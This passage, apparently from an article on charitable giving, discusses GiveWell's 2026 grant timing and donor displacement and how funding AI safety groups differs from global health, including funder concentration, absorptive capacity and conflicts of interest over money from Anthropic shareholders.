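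Both sides have a point, and they differ mainly on timing. If other donors gave about $307 million, as in 2024, and GiveWell granted exactly $1 billion, it would carry roughly $300 million into 2027. A gift made in late 2026 would then fund grants in 2027, when the new wealth is supposed to arrive, which Kaufman argues donors should avoid. If GiveWell instead found another $300 million of good grants in 2026, the gift would help that year. GiveWell's final figures for 2026 should show which happened.

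Other donors' reaction couldn't have cancelled out the grant. Even if they had all left, GiveWell would have lost about $307 million and gained $825 million from Coefficient's increase, a net rise of about $518 million. The other donors' money would also have gone to something else.

### What is different in AI safety?

Donors who leave a crowded grant have fewer alternatives in AI safety than in global health, which has very large funders besides Coefficient, including the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies. AI safety depends much more heavily on Coefficient, so a donor who funds work that Coefficient has missed may be its only funder. Coefficient would also be harder to replace in AI safety if its surge in funding turned out to be temporary.

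AI safety can't absorb a surge of money as easily as global health can. Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell partly because it can deliver more vaccines and bednets faster than Coefficient can expand advocacy or scientific research. AI safety groups need researchers and managers, and there may not be enough of them yet, so the benefit of each extra dollar probably falls faster for established groups than for bednets. That makes early grants to founders and training programmes more attractive, if someone later funds the people and groups they produce.

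Expected AI progress also affects global health and AI safety giving differently. Coefficient thinks transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could reduce the need for global health giving by making everyone richer. For AI safety, money that arrives after the critical systems exist may be nearly useless. Both are reasons to spend sooner, but the second also means that later donations are a poor replacement for a grant that a funder withholds this year.

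The source of the money also matters more. A bednet charity can take a donation of Anthropic shares without compromising its work, but a group that evaluates Anthropic's models may not be able to. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does take money from large AI companies. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, are unlikely to get much from Anthropic's shareholders.

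Kaufman's argument for giving early is weaker for groups like these, because their budgets may not jump next year. Donors with no ties to AI companies can give to them in any year with less risk of displacing the new money. The new money could still help these groups indirectly. If Anthropic's employees pay for alignment research that other donors currently support, those donors could give that money to METR or PauseAI instead.
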